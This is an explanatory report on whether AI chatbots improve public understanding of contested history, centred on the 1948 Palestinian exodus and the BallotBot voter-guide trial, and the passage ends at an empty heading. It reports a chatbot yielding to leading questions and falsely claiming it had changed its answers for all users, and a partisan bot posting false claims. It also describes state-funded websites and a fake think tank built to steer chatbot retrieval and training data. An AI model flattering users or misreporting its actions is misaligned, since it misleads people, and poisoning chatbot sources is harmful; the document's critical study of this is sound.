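# Can AI chatbots improve public understanding of contested political history?

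## What is being asked, and how question-answering bots work

A question-answering bot, or chatbot, is a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that answers typed questions in prose. The answers are written by a large language model, which a company has trained on very large amounts of text to continue text, and then trained further to answer as people prefer. Some of the questions people type concern contested history, meaning past events where groups with a present stake still dispute what happened, why, who was responsible or what to call it. Examples include why a population left its villages and how many people died in a massacre that a government denies.

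The question is whether chatbots leave people better informed than a search engine, an encyclopaedia or the original documents would. People might learn more from a chatbot, or learn the same amount in less time. They might also absorb a slant without noticing it, because the answer comes in one even tone with no named author.

Many people now read such answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About half use chatbots, and about four in ten use them to search for information, but only 13% get news from them. Six in ten read AI overviews, the machine-written summaries that search engines show above their ordinary results, so people who avoid chatbots may still read AI-written answers. Worldwide, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's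 *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Users' most common reasons were wanting more depth or explanation (42%) and speed (39%). It is unknown how much of this use involves questions about history.

### From training to answer

Suppose someone types: why did Palestinians leave their homes in 1948? Most of what shapes the answer happened long before the question.

In the first stage of training, software splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, by lowering the average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it). This formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, so the model can more easily produce a claim repeated on thousands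 of pages than a correction found on three. The collection is also missing some sources. In the mid-1980s, the Israeli historian Benny Morris found an Israeli military intelligence analysis of why Arabs were leaving in 1948. After Morris wrote about it in 1986, officials withdrew the document from public access. The full text appeared only in 2019, when the Akevot Institute, an Israeli research group, published another copy it had found. Until then, a model could have learned about the document only from secondhand accounts.

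Rare facts cause a different problem. The date on which a particular village emptied may appear in only a handful of documents, too few for the model to learn it reliably, but the model can still write a fluent sentence with a date in it. This is how fabrication, often called hallucination, arises, in which an answer presents an invented fact, quotation or source as real.

The next stage uses human preferences. In the classic version, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score r, such that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Companies also have AI models rate answers using written guidelines. The opinions of the raters and of whoever wrote the guidelines can therefore influence the chatbot. A rater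 who has only a few minutes and no archive to check may well prefer a tidy, confident answer to a correct one that hedges. Raters also tend to like agreement, which teaches the model to go along with the user. A guideline to stay neutral on politics can produce false balance, which means presenting a well-supported account and a poorly supported one as equally credible. A slant that these two stages produce without anyone asking for it is a latent bias.

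A chatbot's answers also depend on its instructions. The operator, the company or group that runs the chatbot, can begin every conversation with text that the user normally never sees. This text may set the tone, forbid some topics, or tell the model to defend one side in a conflict. The same model can therefore power both a cautious general assistant and an advocate's bot. A slant that follows from an instruction, whether from the operator or the user, is a prompted bias.

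Most leading chatbots can also look things up, a process called retrieval. The system turns the question into search queries, collects pages from the web or a chosen collection, selects the passages that seem closest in wording or meaning, and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The answer usually includes links. Retrieval helps most with rare facts, such as the village's date, which may now be in the model's input. But the search ranking, or the person who chose the collection, determines which historians' work is included. A selected passage can also leave out a date or qualification given two paragraphs earlier in the source, and a linked page may not support the claim beside it. Many users would miss these problems because they don't regularly open the sources. The Reuters Institute found that 9% of people across 27 countries and territories use chatbots for news. Somewhat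 under half of these users, or 4% of all people, say they always or often click through to the sources.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. "Why did the Palestinians flee?" and "Why did Israel expel the Palestinians?" each assume part of the answer, and a model trained to be helpful tends to answer within those terms. The language the question is written in and anything the user wrote earlier in the conversation also make a difference. Finally, the program usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so two people who type identical words can get different answers.

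### Why Palestinians left in 1948

The war began as fighting between Jews and Arabs in British-ruled Palestine after the United Nations voted for partition in November 1947. It widened when Arab states invaded in May 1948, after Israel declared independence. Historians of nearly every camp agree that well over half a million Palestinian Arabs lost their homes in what became Israel, that most of them never returned, and that from the summer of 1948 the Israeli cabinet barred them from returning. They also agree that Jewish forces expelled some communities and that Arab commanders told some others to go.

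The total number of Palestinian Arab refugees is disputed. *How Many Palestinian Arab Refugees Were There?* (Karsh, 2011) adds up the refugees from each abandoned town and village and gets 583,000 to 609,000, near the Israeli government's figure of 550,000 to 600,000 at the end of the war. Morris uses 700,000. A United Nations survey mission calculated 751,000, while the relief lists held more than 950,000 names. The United Nations relief agency attributed the gap between those last two figures to different methods, since the mission calculated from population figures and the lists were made for handing out rations. Karsh cites an official who complained that families who moved were put on several lists and that the dead stayed on them. Assumptions affect the estimates as much as fraud does. As a check, Karsh extrapolates from British village statistics of 1945, subtracts the 160,000 Arabs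 who ended up inside Israel, and gets 536,000 to 566,800 refugees. The Palestinian researcher Salman Abu-Sitta starts from the same kind of statistics, adds four years of growth at 3.8% a year (which alone raises the starting population by 16%), and gets 804,767. "About 700,000" is a reasonable short answer, but a reader who wants to understand the dispute needs to know who made each estimate and which people they counted.

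People disagree more about why Palestinians left in 1948. Shlaim's *The Debate about 1948* summarises the conventional Israeli account, in which Palestinians fled mainly because their leaders told them to, despite Jewish pleas to stay. Efraim Karsh still defends a version of this. His *Reclaiming a Historical Truth* calls the tragedy "exclusively of their own making" and gives Haifa as the main example, a city that tens of thousands left under what Karsh describes as orders and bullying from their own side. In contrast, the Palestinian historian Walid Khalidi and the Israeli historian Ilan Pappé argue that Zionist leaders planned the expulsion. Their main evidence is Plan Dalet, which the Haganah, the main Jewish militia, drew up in March 1948. It instructed units to expel the inhabitants of villages that resisted. Yoav Gelber, another Israeli historian, replies that the plan let villages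 that did not resist stay under military rule, and that its purpose was to prepare for invasion. Pappé answers that occupation always provokes some resistance, so in practice no village was safe.

*For the record* (Morris, 2004) rejects both accounts. Morris argues that most refugees did not leave on Arab orders, and that there was no master plan either. Most fled as attacks reached them or their neighbours, and Israeli troops expelled others. Newly opened archives made Morris's picture of both sides harsher. They revealed about two dozen massacres of Arabs, but also far more Arab instructions to leave than Morris had first found, many of them for women, children and the old. Morris also thinks that decades of talk among Zionist leaders about "transfer", the removal of Arabs to other countries, had prepared people's minds for what happened.

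The intelligence analysis that Morris found is good evidence on part of this. In the IDF Intelligence Department's *Migration of Eretz Yisrael [Palestine] Arabs* (1948), Israeli army officers attributed at least 55% of the movement to operations by the Haganah and the new army, and about 15% to the Irgun and Lehi, two smaller Jewish armed groups. They attributed about 5% to Arab orders and 10% to general fear. They also noted how effective shelling and Arabic loudspeakers had been in Haifa, Karsh's main example. These officers had no obvious motive to exaggerate their own side's part, and their figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the refugees' leaders were mainly to blame. Most scholars today also see Jewish attacks, expulsions and the fear of both as the main causes. An answer that gave the "orders" account equal standing would therefore be false balance.

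The analysis stops at 1 June 1948, though, before the largest expulsions. It covers 391,000 people, a little over half of Morris's total, with a stated error of 10 to 15%. Its percentages sometimes refer to people and sometimes to villages. A chatbot that retrieved the sentence with the 70% total but not the page with the dates could easily present that figure as covering the whole war.

A list of triggers also does not show what anyone intended. According to a favourable review in Middle East Quarterly, Karsh's *Palestine Betrayed* argues that most refugees left before the Jewish offensive of April 1948 or before Jewish forces came near their homes. The intelligence officers would have agreed that many left early, but when people fled just after a neighbouring village fell, the officers counted that as an effect of the attack. So people can agree on who left when and still disagree on why.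 The underlying dispute is about responsibility, which archives cannot settle. Arabs argue that there would have been no refugees without Zionism, and Zionists reply that there would have been none without the war that the Arab side began. Morris regards both statements as unavoidable.

The words people use for these events imply a position on them. The Claremont Review of Books notes that Palestinians call the war al-nakba, the catastrophe, while Israelis call it the War of Independence. "Fled" suggests that people chose to leave, while "expelled" suggests an order. "Ethnic cleansing" adds a moral judgement, one that many historians think the events deserve. The intelligence officers wrote "migration". Even "left", in the question above, somewhat understates what happened to a family that soldiers marched out of Lydda.

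Here are two answers that a chatbot could give. Both draw on Morris and on the intelligence analysis.

> In July 1948 Yitzhak Rabin, then an officer, signed an order to expel the inhabitants of Lydda. Israeli military intelligence attributed about 70% of the Arab flight up to June 1948 to Jewish military action. Jewish forces carried out some two dozen massacres during the war. Israel's cabinet then barred the refugees from coming home.

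> Wealthy Arab families were among the first to go. Arab leaders told many villages to send away women, children and the old, and ordered some villages to evacuate completely. In March 1948 the Haganah's high command instructed its units to respect the rights of Arabs in the Jewish state. Two months later the Arab states invaded.

Every sentence in both would pass a fact-check. But a reader of the first would probably conclude that Israel drove the Palestinians out, while a reader of the second would probably conclude that the Palestinians' own leaders and the war did. This is called framing, which means selecting, ordering and wording true statements so that they suggest a particular view. Experiments at Yale with summaries by ChatGPT and Wikipedia found that framing can affect readers.

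### What would count as an improvement

To say that chatbots "materially improve" understanding could mean several things, and a chatbot might do well on one and badly on another:

- People recall more facts, such as the rough number of refugees or what happened at Lydda.
- They hold fewer false beliefs. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, combined this with the first measure in a British trial, counting more belief in true statements and less in false ones as knowledge.
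- They can state each side's case in a form that its supporters would accept as fair.
- Their confidence matches their knowledge. Of the statements that someone is 80% sure about, roughly 80% should be true.
- They reach the same level in less time.

Either of the two answers above would raise a reader's score on a factual quiz, but it could also leave the reader surer of a one-sided story and less able to explain the other one. Asking users whether they feel informed does not help much, because a fluent but one-sided answer can also make people feel informed. About three in ten US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that chatbots help keep them informed, while 5% said chatbots hurt.

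Whether chatbots "materially" improve understanding also depends on the size of the improvement. Researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. If scores on a ten-question quiz have a spread of two points, a d of 0.2 means that one group averaged 0.4 more correct answers than the other. That gain may be worth having if it costs nothing and lasts, but a test taken five minutes after reading cannot show whether it lasts.

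The answer then depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Almost any accurate paragraph will look good compared with no research at all. A search engine is harder to improve on, and the comparison is changing because its results page may now open with an AI overview. An encyclopaedia gives everyone the same text, with references and, on Wikipedia, a public record of who changed what, but it takes longer to read and does not answer follow-up questions.

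A primary source, meaning a document or testimony from the time, can show how the people involved thought. In the intelligence analysis, officers write of "our hostile actions" and remark that nobody had tried fixing loud sirens to bombing aircraft, which might have had a great impact. Few summaries would keep that remark, though it conveys the officers' attitude better than the percentages do. But someone who read only this document would not know about the expulsions of July or the factual errors that Morris found in it.

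Researchers have mostly studied chatbots through audits and randomised trials. In an audit, they put fixed questions to the programs and grade the answers. Audits are cheap, can cover hundreds of events and can catch rare but serious errors, but they don't show what users learn. Real users may phrase the question differently, doubt the answer, ask a second question or open a link, and the pages they would have read instead may contain the same mistake. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to different sources and then compare what they know or believe. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups beyond ordinary random variation comes from the source and not from the kind of person who prefers chatbots. However, these trials cover only a few topics and one or two models, and the participants read because they are paid to.

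Both kinds of study become outdated quickly. Most published trials used models from 2023 to 2025. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, which may not make the same mistakes as their predecessors at the same rate. Fabrication rates are probably the least applicable of the older findings, since both the models and their retrieval have changed. Findings about how people respond to a slanted but accurate text should hold up better, because they depend more on the reader than on the program. Only new tests can show whether the newest models slant their accounts in the same direction as the old ones.

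## Bots built to explain the Israeli–Palestinian conflict

Advocates on both sides have built bots about this conflict. Some answer questions when asked, as ChatGPT does, while others argue with strangers on social media.

Pal Chat answers questions about Palestinian history, international law and the latest news. Its founder, Tarik, comes from Bosnia and had help from volunteers at Tech for Palestine, a group that supports pro-Palestinian software projects. According to Tech for Palestine's *Announcing*, the undated page that introduced the bot, Gaza reminded Tarik of the siege of Sarajevo. Serb forces there twice killed dozens of people waiting for food, and the Serb leader Radovan Karadžić blamed the Bosnians themselves. Tarik saw the same kind of denial in Israeli statements and wanted to help people answer it. Pal Chat draws on books about the occupation, Jerusalem and the Nakba, on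 reports by the United Nations, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and on news outlets that Tech for Palestine calls unbiased but does not name. The group promises "honest, factual answers" with a reference for each claim, but does not name the language model that Pal Chat uses.

Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Qatar hosts two bots named after Handala, the barefoot refugee boy in Naji al-Ali's cartoons. The first, *Handala Speaks*, searches hundreds of articles from Electronic Intifada, a Palestinian news site founded in 2001, and teaching material from a project of the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera. Claude then writes an answer from the passages it finds, though HBKU does not say which version of Claude it uses. The articles include news reports, opinion pieces and reviews, so a passage may be an argument about an event rather than an account of it. HBKU advises users to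 check important facts against the "primary sources linked in each response", but an article published after 2001 is a secondary source on the events of 1948, even when it quotes a document or a survivor.

The other Handala bot is labeled more openly. HBKU calls it a "context-based biased" model that reflects the Palestinian perspective up to October 6, presumably the day before the Hamas attack of 2023. HBKU warns that its answers to contemporary or complex questions may be inaccurate. However, it describes the texts behind the bot only as a "specialized dataset", so users can't tell which sources were used.

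FactFinderAI was an automated account on X that promoted Israel's case to about 3,000 followers. In early 2025 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that it had also posted false claims and criticism of Israel. According to Dawn's summary of the report, the bot denied that an Israeli family was murdered on 7 October, claimed that Israel was behind the US ban on TikTok, and called Israeli soldiers "white colonisers in apartheid Israel". L'Orient Today says the remark about soldiers came after the bot misread a post praising the army's ethnic diversity. The bot also urged Germany to recognise a Palestinian state. The New Arab's *Israeli 'propaganda' AI bot turns itself into 'pro-Palestine machine'* (2025) lists another false claim from the Haaretz report, that Hamas was still holding captives it had already released. FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks disinformation, found that the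 bot also contradicted itself. For example, according to Middle East Eye, it sometimes called for governments to defund UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and sometimes praised the agency.

These posts show that telling a model to support one side does not make it reliable even on that side's own facts, though a list of bad posts does not give an error rate. The denial of the murders is the most serious error, because anyone who came to the account to learn about 7 October could have taken it as a correction. Omer Benjakob, who wrote the Haaretz article, blamed a lack of editorial control. An earlier pro-Israel tool, Words of Iron, generates replies with sources but leaves supporters to post them. DFRLab's *Online tool helps social media accounts amplify pro-Israel messages* (2024) reports that the tool's founder described it as a joint initiative with several Israeli government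 offices.

A bot that presents both national accounts would be an obvious alternative to all of these. Project Didi, an Israeli start-up covered by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024), collects both Israeli and Palestinian news, but it uses software to look for shifts in public feeling that might make a peace deal acceptable and does not explain the conflict.

### One question, two collections

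When a user asks why Palestinians left their homes in 1948, a general chatbot with web search can find work by Morris, Karsh and Khalidi, and newspapers of every kind, although it may not use them well. A bot with a closed collection can retrieve only what its makers included.

Suppose a pro-Palestinian collection holds 60 passages about 1948, and two of them describe Arab commanders telling villages to evacuate. The system gives the model five passages for each answer. If it picked them at random, it would include at least one of those two about 16% of the time (1 − (55 × 54)/(60 × 59)). In practice, the selection depends on how the user words the question. "Why did Israel expel the Palestinians?" would mostly match passages about expulsions. "Did Arab leaders tell the Palestinians to leave?" would probably match a passage about Arab orders, but in this kind of collection that passage might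 well dismiss them as a myth. The model may also have learned the other side's account in training, but makers usually instruct it to keep to the passages.

The resulting answer could list only expulsions and massacres, all of them real, with a working link for each. A reader who opened every link would still not learn that Arab commanders emptied some villages themselves.

A pro-Israel collection would produce the opposite problem. It might include an opinion piece from JNS, a Jewish news agency, which argues that most Palestinians abandoned their land "of their own free will". The writer says that Arab leaders told residents to leave Haifa while the city's Jewish mayor begged them to stay, and cites the Institute for Palestine Studies for the claim that most refugees were not forcibly expelled. A link to the article would let readers confirm that the writer made these claims, but they would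 have to find the institute's research to check whether it supports them. Even then, they would not learn what Israeli intelligence officers concluded in 1948, because the collection would not include the officers' analysis.

Citations therefore help readers check what is in an answer, but not notice what is missing. A full list of the documents in the collection would help more. A historian could look through it in a few minutes, as with a book's bibliography, and see that the collection had no Israeli military records or no Palestinian testimony.

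### The case for taking a side

Tech for Palestine argues that general chatbots are already biased. In the group's view, ChatGPT repeats the language of Western media and Israeli public relations because it is trained on the open internet. The group asked ChatGPT and Pal Chat whether Israel is committing genocide, and judged ChatGPT's answer "wishy-washy" and Pal Chat's "clear, concise, and true".

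Supporters of Israel also feel outnumbered. Technion's *Battling Anti-Israel Hate with AI Bots* describes official Israeli public relations as understaffed and underfunded against well-funded propaganda from Iran, Gaza and Russia. A writer in The Jewish Independent (2023) instead complained that the first version of ChatGPT habitually blamed both sides, arguing that this amounted to liberal Zionism, which Israeli voters had just rejected.

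These complaints don't establish which way general chatbots lean, or whether they are neutral, since people with strong views often take even-handed coverage as hostile. Any lean may also vary. Ram's *The Bias in the Machine* describes chatbots' accounts of the Israel–Gaza conflict as differing by language and location.

Whether a chatbot should hedge depends on the question. While the International Court of Justice is still hearing a genocide case against Israel, a chatbot that explains who alleges genocide, on what grounds, and how Israel responds gives a reader more than a plain yes or no would. Hedging in the same way about whether Israeli troops expelled the people of Lydda would be false balance. Advocates are right to object when a chatbot treats these two kinds of question alike.

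The makers also argue that a declared perspective is more honest than a hidden one. This is a good defence of the "context-based biased" model. It works less well for Pal Chat, whose makers present its answers as the truth about the conflict rather than one side's account. They say that its data is "devoid of propaganda" and that users can trust it where they can't trust ChatGPT.

Even an honest label does little for people who choose a bot because they agree with it. Someone who follows Tech for Palestine, asks Pal Chat about 1948 and gets the expected answer may come away more confident without having learned anything. An essay from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) argues that chatbots built on a single news outlet repeat that outlet's bias, while many users trust them to give the complete picture. It is not known how many people choose bots because they agree with them.

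The same bots could be quite useful to a different reader. A student who has only heard the Israeli account might understand the Palestinian one better from Handala than from ChatGPT's summary, because the collection contains the arguments in their supporters' own words. A teacher could put the same question to bots from each side and ask a class which differences between their answers are about facts and which are about blame.

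All of this is speculation about users, because neither Tech for Palestine nor HBKU reports any test of what people learn from its bots. Tech for Palestine calls Pal Chat a pilot and asks for feedback by email. The press reports on FactFinderAI describe its posts but not their effect on followers' beliefs.

### Attempts to change general chatbots

Far more people use ChatGPT or Gemini than Pal Chat, so some advocates try to change the answers that general-purpose chatbots give.

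Pomerantz, in *How You Can Help Train Major AI Platforms to Tell the Truth*, suggests arguing with chatbots. The article appeared in the Algemeiner, a Jewish newspaper, and reproduces an edited conversation with ChatGPT from some time after May 2025. Pomerantz asked whether Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, and ChatGPT listed the court case, the allegations by UN experts and others, and Israel's denials. Pomerantz then asked leading questions about whether much of the information came from the Gaza health ministry, whether Hamas controlled the ministry, and whether terrorist organisations were unreliable. ChatGPT answered yes each time. Pomerantz then cited a CIA estimate that Gaza's population had grown by 2.2% between 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT at first dismissed this as a projection, but accepted it when pressed. By the end, it said that claims of genocide were "more likely to be untrue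 than true".

The argument has gaps that ChatGPT did not point out. Figures from an unreliable source need checking, but they aren't necessarily false. Population growth doesn't settle the question of genocide, because the legal definition requires intent to destroy a group in whole or in part. A user with the opposite view could probably have led ChatGPT to the opposite conclusion with equally selective questions. This is a poor way to learn about a conflict, because the user mostly gets their own opinion back, apparently confirmed by a machine.

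Pomerantz also asked ChatGPT to change its approach for everyone, and it falsely replied that it had. A conversation adds text to the model's input for that user, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, and other people's conversations start without that text. Companies do train later models on some conversations, so a large campaign might conceivably have an effect. Pomerantz concedes that one conversation probably won't produce a permanent change but says AI experts expect that many conversations will. The article reports no attempt to repeat the question from another person's account, which would have been an easy check.

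Israel's government has paid for a more practical method, publishing web pages that chatbots might retrieve. In September 2025 Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, registered the firm Clock Tower X as an agent of Israel under US law. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) quotes the contract's stated aim, a national campaign "to combat antisemitism". The firm also promised in the contract to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed in the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* that the sites were meant to influence chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He denied running a "foreign influence campaign" and pointed out that the firm had disclosed everything in public filings.

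Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the value of the contract at $46.5 million. Public filings roughly support that figure, but they do not show that all the money went to chatbots. In June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) disclosed seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, or $31.5 million, from Havas, an advertising group working for Israel. The Intercept (2026) reports an initial contract worth $6 million, and the Washington Examiner reports a later lump sum of $6 million plus $3 million for advertising. If these were separate payments, the total is $46.5 million. However, Clock Tower X listed all seven payments as "Digital Advertising" in the June filing and did not mention chatbots. The Intercept also found that some of the contract money went to a company running a mass texting campaign. The websites account for an unknown share of the total.

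There are about ten of these sites, and most get only a few hundred visitors a month. One promotes the US–Israeli alliance, another presents itself as a fact-checker, and a third criticises Iran. Parscale believed that chatbots relied mainly on anti-Israel material, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). Parscale's team built a simulated AI platform to see what it would pick up from the sites, and found that well-sourced, tightly organised text in a factual tone did best. Scott Stouffer, technology chief of Market Brew, which did this work, told Axios that the idea of persuading AI systems directly was "a misconception". In Stouffer's view, people can only make information easier to retrieve. Stouffer has a commercial interest in that method, but this description is closer to how the systems work than Pomerantz's is.

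The evidence on whether it works is mixed. In April 2026, Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in words taken from one of the sites, and ChatGPT cited none of them. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either. Drop Site News did get chatbots to cite the sites in July 2026, as Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026) recounts. Perplexity, an AI search engine, answered "yes" when asked whether more military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, and its main source was one of Parscale's sites. Microsoft's Copilot cited the sites too. Drop Site then asked five chatbots about the latest news on another of the sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini disclosed that it was part of an Israeli campaign, while Perplexity and Copilot did not.

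A spokesperson for Perplexity replied that its links let people read the original text and draw their own conclusions. Each site has a notice at the bottom naming the State of Israel, but readers have to open the link and scroll down to see it, which most users don't regularly do.

Drop Site's question about military cooperation also gave the campaign its best chance, because a site had been made to answer it. The question concerned current policy, on which a new page may have few close competitors. A page about 1948 competes with decades of books, articles and encyclopaedia entries, so the same method would probably work less well for that history.

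The sites may also influence models during training. Drop Site found them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI companies use as training material. A slant learned this way would be harder to catch, because the answer would not link to the sites. Disinformation experts who reviewed the analysis concluded that the campaign was working, but the sites' presence in the archive is weak evidence of that. Companies filter the archive before training, and a few hundred articles are a tiny part of its billions of pages. Better evidence would be a model that repeated the sites' distinctive claims with web search turned off, when an earlier version had not.

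Another Israeli-funded project deals directly with 1948. In August 2026, a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing footnoted reports under titles that resemble questions to a chatbot. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), a marketing firm called Piro created the fake think tank for the Israeli government's advertising agency. Piro has received $900,000 from Israel. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) counted 124 reports in nine days, totaling more than 560,000 words, an average of about 4,500 words each. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of them through an AI-text detector, which flagged 11 with high confidence, although such detectors make mistakes. By late September, Thakker (2026) had reported in *SCOOP* on another site of this type.

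One of the reports, the Hanover Institute's *Did Israel Expel Palestinians From Their Land?* (2026), begins with Morris's figure of roughly 700,000 refugees and credits him for it. According to its subtitle, its evidence comes from the archives, Israel's founding declaration and votes at the United Nations. The declaration and votes record what governments said they wanted, but they don't show why a particular village emptied.

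Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the firm puts "accurate, sourced facts into the public record". Some of the reports contradict the Israeli government. One finds little support for Benjamin Netanyahu's theory that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents there. Such disagreement may make the site more useful to its sponsor by making it look more like independent research. Alice Lee of NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told Responsible Statecraft that language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations, which these reports have.

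Responsible Statecraft inferred the project's purpose from the site's design and Piro's advertising, and did not report any chatbot citing the site. If a chatbot did cite it, the user would probably see a sentence about 700,000 refugees with a link labelled "Hanover Institute for Public Policy". A visitor to the site could at least find the small disclaimer at the bottom of the page.

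## BallotBot: a bot and a voter guide compared

The makers of Pal Chat and the Handala bots report no test of whether people learn more from a bot than from the documents behind it. Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran such a test in *BallotBot*, using the measures that Californians voted on in November 2024. Their bot drew on the state's official voter guide, which includes arguments from both sides, and the comparison group read the guide itself. Because the measures concerned current policy, the trial is better evidence about how people find facts in a document than about how they learn to understand a war.

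### What participants did

The researchers recruited 1,463 California voters through Prolific, which pays people to take surveys. Their average age was 38, about 80% had a higher education, and 54% were Democrats and 17% Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three ballot measures: a minimum wage of $18 an hour (Proposition 32), wider powers for local rent control (Proposition 33), or heavier penalties for some drug and theft crimes (Proposition 36). They also randomly gave each person either BallotBot or a web version of the guide's four or five pages on that measure.

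BallotBot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, and retrieved passages only from the guide. Its replies averaged 96 words. In about 11% of exchanges it gave no answer, often because the retrieved passages did not contain one.

The first wave took place around 10 October. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions with the bot or guide open in the same window, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Their knowledge score was the share of questions they answered correctly. Two questions were basic, with answers on the guide's first page or two. The other three were "in-depth", meaning only that the answers came later in the guide. One of these was what fraction of Californians live in communities that already have local rent control. After each question, participants rated their certainty on a four-point scale.

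A week later, 1,169 of them answered three more questions, this time with no source to consult, and explained in writing how they planned to vote. In the third wave, which began the day after the election, 913 people reported whether and how they had voted.

### Results with the source on screen

The table shows the average for the guide group and the same figure plus the estimated effect of BallotBot, adjusted for participants' backgrounds.

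| First-wave outcome | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, basic questions | 82.1% | 81.2% (no clear difference) |
| Correct answers, in-depth questions | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Time per basic question | 52.6 seconds | 58.1 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 67.6 seconds | 60.8 seconds |
| Overconfidence, in-depth questions | 24.8% | 11.2% |
| Time spent on a question of their own | 24.7 seconds | 44.5 seconds |
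| Opened material on another measure | 6.8% | 11.6% |

The gain on in-depth questions is about 0.4 more correct answers out of three, or a Cohen's d of roughly 0.5, which is large for this kind of study. BallotBot did not help with facts on the guide's opening pages, probably because people reading the guide saw those almost at once.

The saving in time is less impressive. BallotBot users took about 11 seconds longer in total on the quiz's two basic questions and about 21 seconds less on the three in-depth ones, so they finished a task of about five minutes roughly 10 seconds sooner. When Ash and colleagues repeated the analysis with the logarithm of time, which gives less weight to a few very slow readers, the saving on in-depth questions was no longer statistically significant, but the delay on basic questions still was.

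Overconfidence, meaning high certainty in a wrong answer, fell by more than half. The researchers interpret this as people judging their own performance better, but it may only reflect fewer errors. The figures cover nearly all participants, including those who made no mistakes and could not be overconfident, so the measure tends to fall whenever errors do. Errors on in-depth questions fell by 56% and overconfidence by 55%, so BallotBot users may have been just as sure of their remaining wrong answers as guide readers were.

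To estimate the dollar value of the effort of looking something up, the researchers asked people what payment, up to $1, they would want for answering one more question. A computer then drew a random amount. Anyone who had asked for more than that amount skipped the question, and everyone else answered it for the sum they had named. The standard version of this method pays the random amount instead, because paying people their own bid gives them a reason to inflate it. Someone whose effort is worth c dollars does best with the bid b that maximises (1 − b)(b − c), which is b = (1 + c)/2. A person willing to answer for 10 cents does best by asking for 55 cents. The bids can still be compared between groups, but they are poor estimates of what the effort is worth in dollars.

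On average, BallotBot did not change the bids, which were about 45 cents. It reduced the burden of the task most for less informed and less educated people, and only in the half of the sample that had just learned their quiz scores. In that half, BallotBot lowered bids by about 6 cents among people who had known little about their measure, and by about 12 cents among those without a college education, a group of only 123. The paper does not report quiz scores separately for these groups, so it's unclear whether they also learned more than other people did.

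Ash and colleagues also interpret the extra 20 seconds that BallotBot users spent on their own questions as greater curiosity. But about 73% of people in both groups said they had found their answer, so BallotBot users may have needed the extra time just to type to the chatbot and read its replies. Opening material on another ballot measure is better evidence of curiosity, since nobody paid participants to do it, but nearly nine in ten BallotBot users didn't open any.

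### A week later

Without a source to consult, the guide group got 66.2% of the questions right and the BallotBot group 65.9%. The margin of error is about three points, so BallotBot users probably kept less than a quarter of their earlier lead.

That lead may never have reflected what BallotBot users had learned. The first quiz tested how well people could look up an answer, and many BallotBot users pasted the quiz questions straight into the bot. Pasted questions made up 35% of all messages, more than three per person in a five-question quiz. Since nobody took the quiz before seeing a source, the trial also can't show how much either group learned in total.

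The BallotBot group's written explanations were no better than the guide group's either. GPT-4 scored the quality of their reasoning from 1 to 10, and the BallotBot group averaged 0.17 points below the guide group's 4.96, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

About one in seven people in each group went back to their source during the week. Those who returned to BallotBot scored 9 points higher on the second quiz than other BallotBot users, while those who returned to the guide scored 0.8 points higher than other guide readers on their written explanations. Ash and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may help people answer questions about a policy without helping them argue about it. That would matter for history, where people need to weigh explanations as well as recall dates. However, participants chose whether to return, and those who went back to BallotBot were older and much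 less likely to be Republican than those who didn't. The contrast between the two sources is also too small to rule out chance.

Another trial found a similar loss. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested a fact-checking chatbot in the United States, India and Singapore in late 2024 and early 2025. The chatbot, which ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, led people step by step through checking real photographs with false captions. Immediately afterwards, its users were slightly better than an untreated group at telling true claims from false ones (d = 0.097). A week later, without the chatbot, that advantage was gone. They also describe an earlier experiment with 894 people in the United States and India. People who got political information from a chatbot felt they had learned more than those who read the same content as a list, but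 were worse at spotting misinformation.

BallotBot had no clear effect on voting. About 85% of each group said they had voted on their measure. The estimated share of "yes" votes was 1, 9 and 9 percentage points higher with BallotBot on the three measures, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The trial does not establish that the bot was neutral, because only 218 to 262 people reported a vote on each measure, and for rent control and criminal penalties the data are compatible with anything from a small drop in "yes" votes to a rise of about 20 points.

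### The registered plan

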